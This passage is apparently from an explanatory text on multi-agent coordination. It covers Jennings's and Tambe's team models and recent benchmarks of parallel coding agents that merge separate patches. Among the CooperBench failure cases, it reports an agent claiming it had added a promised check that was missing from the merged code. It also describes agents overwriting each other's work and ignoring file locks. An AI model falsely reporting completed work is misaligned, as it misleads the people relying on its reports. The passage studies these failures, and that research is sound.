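Even the responsible group wasted some effort, because a duty to tell the others about a problem doesn't help anyone notice it sooner. The monitoring program took seven cycles to complete each check and recognised a problem only at the end of the check.

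The size of the differences depends partly on a time limit in the design. When the diagnosis program gave up without telling anyone, the monitoring program would have waited forever for its result, so Jennings made it stop waiting after 80 cycles. A shorter limit would have reduced the waste in the implicit and selfish groups.

### The cost of agreeing first

The implicit group was clearly faster. Its first program started work at cycle 7, and the other two joined as soon as they received its message. The responsible group first had to choose its members and agree on a timetable.

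| Time for a message to arrive | First program starts, implicit group | All programs start, responsible group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | Cycle 7 | Cycle 19 |
| 15 cycles | Cycle 7 | Cycle 131 |

Each extra cycle of delay per message postponed the responsible group's start by eight cycles on average. With the slowest messages, the responsible group started 124 cycles after the first program in the implicit group, although the job itself takes only 68 cycles. That delay might be too long for an urgent fault.

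Most of this overhead comes from making the agreement, not from the duty to tell others when it no longer holds. Jennings and Mamdani suggest a quicker way of forming teams for urgent work, with the same rules of behaviour once the team has formed. They also point out that programs that often do the same job together wouldn't have to plan from scratch each time. Computing power was less of a problem, and limits on it affected the two groups about equally except when they were severe.

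### Choosing whom to tell

Telling everyone about every change can overload the channel and distract agents that don't need the news. It can also set off a chain reaction, in which one agent's small adjustment makes others adjust their plans and announce those changes too.

In *Commitments and conventions*, Jennings proposes a policy for busy channels based on how much one agent's work depends on another's. An agent that finishes a task tells everyone whose work is related to it. If it gives the task up, it always tells those who can't succeed without the task. It also tells those who would have benefited from the task if the channel has room. This resembles STEAM's formula, since miscoordination does the most harm when others can't succeed without the task.

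Both methods require the agent to know who depends on it, and members of the implicit group lacked this knowledge. Jennings therefore sets a stricter minimum for a team that has made a joint commitment. A member that is no longer committed to the goal or to the team must tell all the others.

### When messages get lost

Agents can't strictly follow the rule from joint intentions theory if messages may get lost, because no number of confirmations creates mutual belief. Jennings acknowledges this, and joint responsibility requires a member only to try to inform the others. The experiments varied message delays but not message loss.

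STEAM's formula also assumes that messages arrive. When a team is forming, the leader repeats its proposal if it gets no answer in time. This fixed a breakdown in which two companies shared a radio channel and a commander's first message was lost. Tambe leaves the general problem of lost messages to later work.

The formula can at least indicate how many times to send a message. Suppose half of all messages get lost and nobody can confirm receipt. In the example with the tanks, silence has an expected cost of 10 and each message costs 2. The first message lowers the expected loss by 5 and the second by another 2.5, so both are worth sending. A third would save only 1.25. The pilot should therefore send the message twice and accept a 2.5% chance that the others still don't know about the tanks.

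### When members disagree about the goal

Suppose one pilot decides that fog has made the battle position unreachable, while another thinks the company can get through. The first pilot can announce its view, but the team can't mutually believe that the goal is impossible while the second pilot disagrees. Joint intentions theory requires the first pilot to keep trying to make its view mutually believed, but doesn't include a way to resolve the disagreement.

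STEAM avoids the deadlock by letting the leader decide what to do next, and members follow that decision even if they would have preferred another. When a pilot reports a reason to end a task, the others check whether it is one of the accepted reasons, but STEAM's published procedure has no step for checking whether the report is true. A pilot that mistakes a farm vehicle for a tank could therefore divert the whole company, although the helicopters would stay together.

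STEAM reduces this risk by letting a pilot express doubt. Suppose the pilot thinks there is a 50% chance that the vehicle is a threat, and a false alarm would mean a loss of 20 for the team. With the other numbers from the tank example, silence has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Calling off the flight plan has an expected loss of 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12. The pilot therefore doesn't call it off, but it can send a warning that leaves the plan in place.

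Joint responsibility gives the other members more say. When one member withdraws, the others must work out whether the joint commitment is still viable, rather than rely on that member's report alone. If they reach different conclusions, they are again deciding separately and must negotiate or let someone decide for them. Jennings's experiment didn't test such disagreement, because every problem in it was real and the other programs accepted the news.

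## Coding agents that cannot see each other's changes

Coding agents often cannot tell each other about changes while they work, unlike Tambe's pilots, who could use the radio. Several agents, each running on a language model, edit separate copies of one program, and nobody merges the edits until the agents have finished.

### How separate edits become one program

Programmers usually keep a shared program in Git, a tool that stores every earlier version. Each agent starts from the same version and works on its own copy, called a branch. The agent's finished changes form a patch, a list of lines to add to and remove from the starting version. In many projects, the agent submits its patch as a pull request, which others can review before adding it to the main version.

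Git merges two patches by comparing both with the starting version. If one patch changes line 10 and the other changes line 300, Git applies both. If they change the same line in different ways, Git reports a merge conflict, and a person or an agent has to decide what the line should be.

Git compares text and doesn't run the program, so a clean merge can still produce broken code. Suppose one agent renames a function on line 10 and another adds a call to the old name on line 300. Git finds no conflict, but the program crashes when it reaches the call.

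The agents' world models partly overlap. Both agents know the starting version, but each knows only its own patch.

### A cache and a bulk update

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which the program keeps running but returns a wrong answer. Two agents start from a service that reads and writes prices directly in a database. Agent A adds a cache, which stores copies of prices that have already been looked up so that they can be read quickly. It also changes the existing update function to delete a price's old copy from the cache. Meanwhile, agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing them to the database.

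The patches merge cleanly. The table follows one price through the merged program.

| Step | Price in database | Price in cache | Program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | None | |
| Someone looks up the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B's function changes the price | 80 | 100 | |
| Someone looks up the price again | 80 | 100 | 100 (should be 80) |

Each patch works alone. With only A's patch, every update goes through the function that clears the cache, and with only B's patch, there is no cache, so every lookup reads the database. A's cache requires any code that changes a price to also delete the cached copy. B couldn't know this rule because A introduced it while B was working.

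If B's function had happened to pass each price to the existing update function, the merged program would have cleared the cache and avoided the problem.

Tests can also miss the error. A simple test of B's function might change a price and then check that a lookup returns the new one. This test would pass even after the merge, because it doesn't look up the price before changing it, so the cache is still empty.

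### Counting only the failures that merging creates

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to measure such failures. It runs one set of tests, covering both tasks, on A's patch alone, on B's patch alone and on the two combined. The measure is

Δ_blind = the number of tests that fail with the combined patches but pass with each patch alone.

If tests 3, 4 and 5 fail after the merge but test 3 already failed with B's patch alone, Δ_blind is 2. "Blind" means that neither agent saw the other's change. A pair counts only if each patch passes the tests for its own task. The benchmark merges the same patches it tested separately, so an agent can't affect the result by writing different code the second time. Several failing tests can have the same cause, so Δ_blind isn't the number of defects.

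Two of STALE's three kinds of task use helpers, small functions that other parts of a program call. All the agent experiments use Django, a framework for building websites.

| Kind of task | The two changes | Result without information about the other change |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | An agent uses four helpers added for the test, and a script changes one to four of them. | 2.5 new test failures per run on average |
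| Reviewed | Agents solve two tasks taken from real changes that Django's developers had accepted. | New failures in 1 of 834 runs |
| Constructed | An agent uses one of 12 real Django helpers, and a script changes that helper. | New failures in 105 of 108 runs |

In the synthetic and constructed tasks, the script renames a helper, adds a required argument or changes the form of its result. One real helper, phone2numeric, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The script renamed it while an agent was writing a function that strips spaces and hyphens from a number and then calls phone2numeric. The patches merged cleanly, but the program crashed because the old name no longer existed.

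The researchers then repeated the constructed tasks with a short, accurate message telling the agent what the other change had done. The message rescued 89 of the 108 runs, including all 36 in which the result had changed form. Success varied by helper, from nine of nine runs for phone2numeric to three of nine for urlencode.

When the script had added a required argument, the agent sometimes edited the helper itself and caused a merge conflict. Of the patches that merged cleanly, 93% succeeded, which implies that roughly a dozen of the 19 failures were merge conflicts. These conflicts are less dangerous than the original failures because Git reports them.

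In the synthetic tasks, a message of about 130 tokens (roughly a hundred words) reduced the average number of new failures from 2.5 to 0.04. But the messages in both experiments described a finished change completely and correctly. Agents working at the same time could send only their plans or unfinished code, and Xia and colleagues haven't tested whether that would be enough.

### Why real changes almost never clashed

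The 834 runs used 417 pairs of reviewed changes, and the two changes in each pair edited at least one file in common. After the researchers corrected two problems with the testing, only a single new failure remained, in one run. Before that, the changes in many pairs had seemed to interfere with each other, because some agents had edited the test files and the researchers had tested each separate patch only on its own task. If B's patch alone broke one of A's tests, the failure appeared only after the merge.

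This result is compatible with the 97% failure rate on the constructed tasks. The chance that merging two patches causes a failure is

P(one patch breaks something the other relies on) × P(the merged program fails, if so).

In the constructed tasks, the first probability is 1 because the script always makes a breaking change to a helper that the agent has to use. The experiment therefore measures only the second probability, which is naturally high when an agent can't know a function's new name.

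For the reviewed changes, the first probability was probably close to zero before the experiment began, because developers and reviewers had already had a chance to make the changes compatible. Selection may have lowered it further. The researchers discarded about 36% of a representative batch of candidate pairs because the developers' patches had merge conflicts, and another third because the tests didn't behave as expected from a shared starting version. In one pair, the later developer had started from a version that already contained a helper from the earlier change, so the two developers hadn't worked in parallel.

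Neither experiment measured how often merges fail in daily work. If one patch broke something the other relied on in 5% of pairs, nearly 5% of merges would fail, but nobody knows whether the real figure is 5% or 0.1%. Xia and colleagues say that finding out would require records of agents working in parallel, captured before anyone reviews or repairs their code.

Even a low failure rate could matter for a large team, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of patches. A hundred patches form 4,950 pairs, so if one pair in 834 failed, about six would fail. That estimate is probably too high for pairs that have no file in common, but it leaves out failures that occur only when three or more patches are combined.

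### Dividing the work before anyone starts

If one program or person knows all the tasks beforehand, it can try to keep them from clashing. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, treats this as a scheduling problem. Each task comes with a scope, the files it will change, and a list of the contracts it relies on, such as the format in which another part of the program stores its data. The planner then does the following:

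1. If one task relies on something that another will change, the planner schedules the change to merge first.
2. If two tasks would change the same file, the planner gives the file to the first task on the list and tells the other agent to stay out of it.
3. It divides the tasks into batches in which no two tasks change the same file, so the agents in a batch can work in parallel.

Here is how the planner would handle four invented tasks for an online shop.

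| Task | Changes | Relies on | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store invoice amounts in cents | Invoice file | Nothing | Start now and merge before the totals |
| Add up a customer's invoices | Totals file | Invoice format | Start now, write for amounts in cents and merge after the invoice change |
| Add a login button | Menu file | Nothing | Start now |
| Add a search box | Menu file | Nothing | Start in the second batch and put the new code in a separate file |

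The planner has described the new format, so the agent working on the totals can write for it without waiting for the invoice change.

Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, compares agents that get no coordination, agents warned that a teammate may be editing a certain file, and agents given instructions by the planner. A run succeeds if the patches merge without a conflict and the merged program passes a test. Nine scenarios use scripted agents. In another, real agents handle a change like the one to the invoices above, where an amount is renamed and converted from dollars to cents.

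| | No coordination | Warning | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted scenarios that succeeded | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Merge conflicts in those scenarios | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Invoice change, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Invoice change, GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Invoice change, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The only scripted scenario that succeeded without coordination was a control with unrelated tasks. Warnings worked as well as planning when agents worked one after another, but when they worked at the same time, the warnings came after they had written the conflicting code. In tests with up to 32 scripted agents rewriting one file, the planner prevented every conflict. Without the planner, the number of conflicts was always one less than the number of agents, with or without warnings.

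A plan also depends on agents following it. In a separate test, all five agents followed instructions to stay out of a file that belonged to another task.

These results don't establish that scheduling itself made the difference for the real agents. The planner gave the agent the exact change to the invoice format, whereas the warning indicated only that something might change. STALE's messages rescued most runs by providing such details without any schedule, so the details may account for much of the planner's advantage. Muku acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two and suggests testing a detailed but late warning. The samples are also small, and Muku built both the planner and the benchmark.

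### Dependencies that nobody has declared

Muku entered the scopes and dependencies by hand. The planner can't infer them from a task description, and it prevents only the clashes that can be detected from them.

The planner might therefore miss the problem with the price cache. Suppose A's cache goes in one file and B's bulk update in another. B relies on the database, which A doesn't change, so the declared scopes show no connection. The planner would let both agents work at once and let their patches merge in either order. B's function would break a rule that didn't exist when the task list was written.

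If both changes belonged in the same file, the planner would put them in separate batches, and the second agent could see the first one's code. But a planner that treated every possible connection as a dependency would leave few tasks to run in parallel.

### When a team does better than one agent

The simplest way to avoid clashing edits is to give the whole job to one agent, which can see everything it has changed. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines when a team does better. It compares single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving each the same tools and overall computing budget. One kind of team had a central coordinator that divided the task and combined the results.

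An earlier version of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), gives these average success rates.

| Type of task | One agent | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% |
| Fixing reported problems in software | 52% | 51% |
| Working in a computer's command line | 34% | 28% |
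| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies the business, and none of them changes anything the others rely on. By contrast, a single agent may need only three steps to craft an object in Minecraft: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the object. Teams split these steps among their agents and used up their budget on messages.

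All four kinds of team did slightly worse than a single agent at fixing software. The worst, at 44%, was the team whose members worked alone before a program combined their answers without comparing them.

Kim and colleagues derive from these results a rule of thumb that adding agents is unlikely to help if a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They checked the rule on configurations from the software and command-line tasks, and it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of them. Below that threshold, adding agents doesn't always help. A single agent scored only 32% at finding information on the web, and a coordinator made no difference.

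The study measures success for a fixed amount of computing, not how soon the job is finished. A company might accept a slightly lower success rate if ten agents could finish in a day what would take one agent a week. The agents in a team worked on the same task, so the study doesn't measure how often separately written patches clash. The newest models it tested date from 2025. Stronger models will exceed the 45% threshold on more tasks, so by this rule there will be less reason to use teams unless a job is too large for one agent.

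### How large teams keep their edits apart

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has run hundreds of agents on one program for weeks at a time. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how the company's engineers came to use central planning. At first they expected planning ahead to be too rigid, because it isn't obvious at the start how to divide a large project.

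At first, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. But agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

The engineers then removed the lock and rejected an agent's entry if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents began to make small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult tasks. The project went for long periods without progress.

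The version that worked separates planning from writing code. Planners explore the program and create tasks, and they can appoint sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task without coordinating with the others. In one experiment, the agents spent nearly a week building a web browser, writing more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin reports that hundreds of workers added code to the same branch with "minimal conflicts", but doesn't say how many conflicts there were or how many clean merges broke something.

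Telling agents to organise themselves this way may not be enough. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 Claude agents that had 12 hours to build a fantasy game in one repository. Some teams had instructions that assigned roles or made one agent the chief executive, but this made little difference, and all the games were bad.

The choice of model mattered more. In teams of 80, agents on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests, but few were merged. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes. Keeping to separate files prevents merge conflicts, but an agent's code can still rely on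 a function that another agent has just renamed.

Anthropic's largest team of agents had a job that suited this approach unusually well. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof.

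Each agent worked on its own branch and asked to merge its proofs into the main version, where a program checked them. The agents claimed tasks and logged finished work in a shared database that they could all write to at once. For the earlier proof, dozens of agents had used a platform that kept each statement and its proof in a separate file, so they could avoid editing the same files. Before Anthropic adopted that platform, attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project.

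Mathematics also makes hidden failures less likely. An agent that uses a theorem relies only on its statement, so another agent can rewrite the proof without affecting anything else. If someone changes the statement, the computer rejects any later proof that no longer follows. The price service had no such check because nothing in the program stated the rule about clearing the cache.

### When one planner is not enough

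A planner can become a bottleneck if every decision has to go through it. If the lead in the Fermat project had needed one minute to give each helper a task, a single round of assignments would have taken 16 hours and 39 minutes, more than half the length of the project. A database in which helpers can claim tasks themselves avoids this delay.

A bottleneck can also form when workers return their finished code. Cursor's engineers first used an integrator to check the workers' code and resolve conflicts. They removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved, and the workers could already handle conflicts themselves. Kim and colleagues also describe the central coordinator in their teams as a bottleneck, although it can catch mistakes before they spread.

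Sub-planners reduce the main planner's load, but they can recreate the original problem at a higher level. If one sub-planner orders a cache and another orders a bulk update, both may miss the connection, as A and B did, so someone still has to compare their plans.

A plan can also become outdated while agents carry it out. Muku's planner makes its schedule once and does not yet adjust it as the work changes. If an agent finds it needs to change a file outside its scope, it must either break the plan or leave its task unfinished until someone revises the plan.

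Finally, a planner needs to know about every task and have authority over every agent. A single company can arrange this, but agents with separate employers may have no planner in common.

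## Coding agents that can exchange messages or take turns

Two developers with different employers may each use a coding agent to change the same program. If no planner assigns their tasks, the agents could still message each other, or one could wait until the other has finished. In experiments with pairs of agents, taking turns has helped much more than exchanging messages.

### Pairs that did worse than one agent

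*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same program. The agents worked at the same time on separate copies and could message each other at any time. Each message appeared automatically in the recipient's next prompt. The researchers then merged the two patches and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they also had a single agent add both features.

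The benchmark has 652 of these tasks, from 12 open-source libraries. The researchers confirmed that the features were compatible by writing code that contains all of them and passes all their tests. But the features usually affect the same code, and in 77% of the tasks the researchers' separate solutions conflicted.

| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents add one each |
|---|---|---|
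| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

The January 2026 paper reports a paired success rate of 25% for the two best models, about half a single agent's rate. Newer models have superseded all five models tested, so the rates themselves are out of date.

Larger groups did even worse. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. More agents also meant more features that all had to work, which would lower the rate somewhat even if the agents coordinated perfectly.

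Dividing the work doesn't have to cause such losses. In a later version of the study, presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved three. Pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could add its own feature alone.

### Ten messages about line numbers

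Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without messages. With GPT-5, an ordinary Git merge produced working code in 14% of tasks without messages and 20% with them. But when software repaired simple merge conflicts, GPT-5 reached 28% with or without messages. None of the five models did significantly better with messages. Messages mostly prevented conflicts that the software could repair anyway.

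One failed pair was extending Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. Jinja has a function that groups the items in a list, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add a case-sensitivity option, switched off by default so that "CA" and "ca" would form one group. Agent 2 had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same few lines of code.

The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. Agent 2 included both options in its patch to avoid a merge conflict, but it reported that case sensitivity was on by default. Agent 1 had mentioned the correct default earlier, yet neither agent noticed the difference, and the task failed.

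The agents may have focused so much on line numbers partly because of their instructions, which were to prevent merge conflicts and to coordinate by giving exact file paths and line numbers. The instructions didn't include comparing how their features should behave.

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, an agent had wrong expectations. It had heard what the other was doing but acted as if that work didn't exist.
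- In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program.
- In 26%, communication failed. One agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange between two agents that were both planning to write the same section of code. One warned the other not to add it. The second agent replied that it would add the complete section, and did so. Its version contained a mistake and replaced the first agent's correct one.

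An agent can't check such claims while the other agent's code is in a separate copy. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes this problem worse, because it makes models less likely to accept claims they can't verify. They suggest that agents paste exact function definitions into their messages, so that the other agent has something definite to check. Agreeing early also seems to help. Merge conflicts occurred in 29% of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 52% of other runs.

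### Two requests that arise separately

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that, unlike those in CooperBench, may not know they have a teammate. Its benchmark, ParallACT, contains 155 tasks from 11 open-source projects. In each task, two developers independently ask their agents to change the same program. One request comes from an existing benchmark of real software problems. The researchers wrote the other request for 27 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote it for the remaining 128.

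In the 85 contradictory tasks, both requests require changes to the same code, and solutions written separately clash. "Contradictory" is slightly misleading, because one program can satisfy both requests. In the terms used for the flatmates and the oven, the conflict is over actions rather than goals.

In the 70 complementary tasks, the two changes have to fit together. They would conflict if, for example, one agent wrote a function that returns a list and the other wrote code that expects a dictionary from it.

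The researchers kept a task only if it passed these checks:

| Version of the program | Contradictory task | Complementary task |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | Fails both requests' tests | Not checked |
| One reference solution alone | Passes its own tests | Fails the joint test |
| Both reference solutions combined | Fails the joint tests | Passes the joint test |
| One solution written for both requests | Passes the joint tests | Not needed |

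Every task therefore has a joint solution. In the contradictory tasks, simply merging the two reference solutions doesn't produce it.

### Two changes to one function

One contradictory task concerns a function in Ansible, a program for managing computers. The function checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name. Developer A wants it to reject letters outside the basic English alphabet and to treat a few reserved words consistently. Developer B wants an optional setting that allows dots, so that "foo.bar" is valid if both "foo" and "bar" are.

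| Text to check | Correct answer | A's solution | B's solution | Joint solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| křížek | Invalid | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| foo.bar, dots allowed | Valid | Error | Valid | Valid |
| foo.1bad, dots allowed | Invalid | Error | Invalid | Invalid |
| foo.křížek, dots allowed | Invalid | Error | Valid | Invalid |

A's solution gives an error in three rows because it doesn't have the new setting. The last row isn't in the benchmark's tests, but it shows why the joint solution has to combine the two sets of rules.

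A's solution replaces the body of the function. B's solution keeps the old body and adds the setting and a few lines above it. Both change the same lines, so Git reports a conflict, and choosing either version leaves the other request unfulfilled. The joint solution takes the setting from B, splits the text at the dots and applies A's rules to each part.

Claude Opus 4.8 found the joint solution when one agent had both requests and whenever two agents took turns. Agents working at the same time always failed, even when they could exchange messages and knew each other's requests.

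### How much messages and turns helped

Mediratta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. Aware agents knew that another agent was working on a related request but could not contact it. Agents with messages could write whenever they liked. Synchronised agents were also told to compare plans before starting, after each significant change and before finishing. Messages went into either a shared file or a separate inbox for each agent.

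Costs are relative to one agent with both requests. They count the text the model reads and writes, weighted by approximate price.

| How the agents worked | Contradictory tasks solved | Cost | Complementary tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| A finishes, then B starts | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| A and B take two turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
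| Same time, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Same time, aware | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Messages, shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Messages, inbox | 30% | 1.61 | 69% | 1.32 |
| Synchronised, shared file | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Synchronised, inbox | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Messages, each told the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

On contradictory tasks, unaware pairs did significantly worse than a single agent. One hand-off recovered most of the loss at almost the same cost as working unaware. Awareness alone made no significant difference. Pairs that exchanged synchronised messages through an inbox did better than pairs with no contact, but the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.04) and, with so many comparisons, could be due to chance. Pairs in which each agent knew the other's request did significantly better still, and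 did not do significantly worse than a single agent.

On complementary tasks, the single agent did significantly better than unaware pairs. The improvement from a hand-off or synchronised messages was not significant, but 35 tasks are too few to rule out a real effect.

The agents that knew each other's requests were also told that someone would merge the two changes and that both requests had to work afterwards. They also had a command for waiting up to 90 seconds for a message. The other agents that could exchange messages had neither, so some of the improvement from 32% to 56% may have come from these differences rather than from knowing each other's requests.

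The researchers repeated the experiment on all 155 tasks with GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash Next, whose weights anyone can download. Each model ran in two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. The table gives the averages over these six combinations.

| How the agents worked | Contradictory tasks solved | Complementary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 60% | 72% |
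| A finishes, then B starts | 60% | 71% |
| Same time, unaware of each other | 19% | 53% |
| Same time, aware | 19% | 58% |
| Messages, shared file | 24% | 66% |
| Synchronised, shared file | 27% | 64% |
| Messages, each told the other's request | 48% | 71% |

With more data, the benefit of messages over awareness alone is statistically clear for both kinds of task. On complementary tasks, where the two changes only have to fit together, messages closed about two thirds of the gap between unaware pairs (53%) and a single agent (72%), bringing pairs to 66%. On contradictory tasks, even synchronised messages closed only a fifth of the corresponding gap.

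Agents with complementary tasks can often succeed once they have agreed on a name or a format. In one example, A's agent had to make a program recognise a type of network switch, and B's agent had to label the software on any switch the program recognised. When the agents didn't know about each other, B's agent wrote its own code for recognising switches, and this clashed with A's. Pairs of Claude agents solved the task in every condition where they knew about each other. Agents with contradictory tasks also have to decide whose version of the shared code goes into the program.

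### Patches that work alone

The unaware agents were good at their own tasks. On contradictory tasks, A's patch passed its own tests 68% of the time, B's passed 92%, and at least one of them passed 98%. Each patch therefore passed its own tests in 68 + 92 − 98 = 62% of the tasks, the same as the single agent's success rate. The merged program worked in only 16% of the tasks.

Even when each agent could run the final tests for its own request as it worked, only 38% of the merged programs passed, although 98% of the patches passed alone. A single agent with the tests for both requests succeeded 98% of the time.

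Mediratta and colleagues examined every failed run by Claude agents working at the same time. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, both patches passed alone but no way of combining them worked, and nearly all of those cases had a merge conflict. Complementary tasks more often failed after a clean merge, as the price cache did. In 53% of those failures, the two halves used different names, function definitions or data formats.

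### Agreements that came too late

In ParallACT, the agents discussed the shared code in 88% of contradictory runs and reached a concrete agreement on names, definitions or who would edit what in 59%. An agent usually sent its first message before it began to edit.

But the other agent often didn't read the message in time. Agents had to run a command to see new messages, and they did so mainly at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished.

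Delivering messages automatically would ensure that a working agent sees them, but CooperBench did this and its agents still gained nothing overall. This suggests that late reading is only part of the problem, although the comparison isn't exact because CooperBench used older models.

Even a concrete agreement often failed to prevent a clash. On contradictory tasks, 61% of the runs with an agreement still had a merge conflict, and only 19% of those succeeded. Sometimes both agents implemented the agreed design in the same function, and Git reported a conflict because their variable names, quotation marks or import order differed. Other pairs avoided the contested code, or each agent left the merge to the other, like the two lazy robots that each waited for the other to step aside.

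These agents hadn't necessarily broken a promise. They had agreed on what the code should do without settling who would write it.

### Naming an owner for the contested code

Pairs that knew each other's requests named an owner for the contested code in 85% of their conversations about contradictory tasks. The share of runs with a merge conflict fell from about two thirds to less than a fifth. Of the runs with a named owner, 61% succeeded, compared with 29% of those without one.

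This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't decide which pairs would name an owner. Pairs may have found it easier to name one when the task was simple or both agents understood it well, and they would have done better then anyway. The sample is also small. The percentages correspond to about 25 successes in the 41 conversations with an owner and two in the seven without, so the difference could be chance. To test whether ownership helps, researchers could instruct a random half of the pairs to name an owner before editing.

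Ownership may still help, because an owner can write one version that serves both requests, leaving no second version to merge. In 15% of the conversations, the agents went as far as having one agent implement both requests while the other withdrew. This in effect reduced the pair to a single agent, which works for two developers but not for a hundred.

Software outside the agents could also enforce ownership. In *Claim Plane* (2026), an agent needs permission before it edits code, and a fixed procedure decides whether two agents can hold edit rights at the same time. The study reports that, on 30 pairs of tasks, the system improved reliability but was limited in how selectively it could let agents work in parallel.

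### Taking turns and overwriting

When B starts after A has finished, B can read A's code without needing a message about it, but B may also delete that code. Mediratta and colleagues counted a hand-off as an overwrite if the later agent removed at least half of the lines the earlier one had just added. Claude agents did this in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks and 5% on complementary ones. The first agent's request worked in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of runs without one.

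Overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs when agents could see the history of earlier changes, although the researchers had expected the history to make them more careful. When agents took two turns each, they could undo each other's work repeatedly, like the eager robots. An agent restored lines that the other had removed in 15% of these runs without the history and 39% with it. The history also made it easy to bring back an old version with one command.

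Judging from their transcripts, the agents often seem to have mistaken the earlier code for a failed attempt at their own request. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told the later agent to continue another agent's earlier work in the repository but didn't mention that the other agent had a different request. Adding that information would be an easy fix to test.

The order of turns can matter too. With the downloadable models, the agents solved 60% of contradictory tasks when A went first but only 46% when B did. Giving each agent a second turn nearly doubled the cost without improving the results.

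Taking turns is also slow, which the table doesn't show. If each agent needs half an hour, a hundred agents taking turns need 50 hours. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that this is impractical for large organisations. But only agents that change the same code, or rely on each other's changes, have to take turns, and the rest can work in parallel. It is hard to identify the agents that must take turns before work starts, particularly when the requests come from people who don't know about each other.

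### Repairing the conflict at merge time

Another option is to let the agents work separately and repair the result. ParallACT combined the patches in three ways: adding both sets of edits together, merging them with Git, and asking a small language model to resolve any remaining conflict. It counted a success if any of the three worked. For unaware Claude agents, the success rates on contradictory tasks were 10%, 14% and 16%. The small model helped more when agents had synchronised their plans through an inbox, raising success from 22% to 32%, though this could be chance. For unaware pairs of the downloadable models, it raised success from 9% to 19%.

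These results don't show how much a capable agent could repair. Khatua and colleagues built the small model for CooperBench and trained it to clean up trivial conflicts. It has only half a billion parameters, and its input includes the conflicting lines and a few lines around them but not the developers' requests. Neither experiment tested a strong model that had both patches, both requests and the tests.

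Testing the merged program can make a large difference. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) examines agents that write neighbouring parts of a program and may both implement the same step. In one case, both parts applied a customer's coupon, so a 10% coupon would reduce a price of 100 to 81 instead of 90. Each part was correct if the other left the discount out. Two methods that verified merges before accepting them solved all 11 runs with such conflicts, while a method that accepted every change solved none. But verification requires a test that detects the double discount, and two developers who don't know about each other may not have written one that covers both changes.

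### Rules that software enforces

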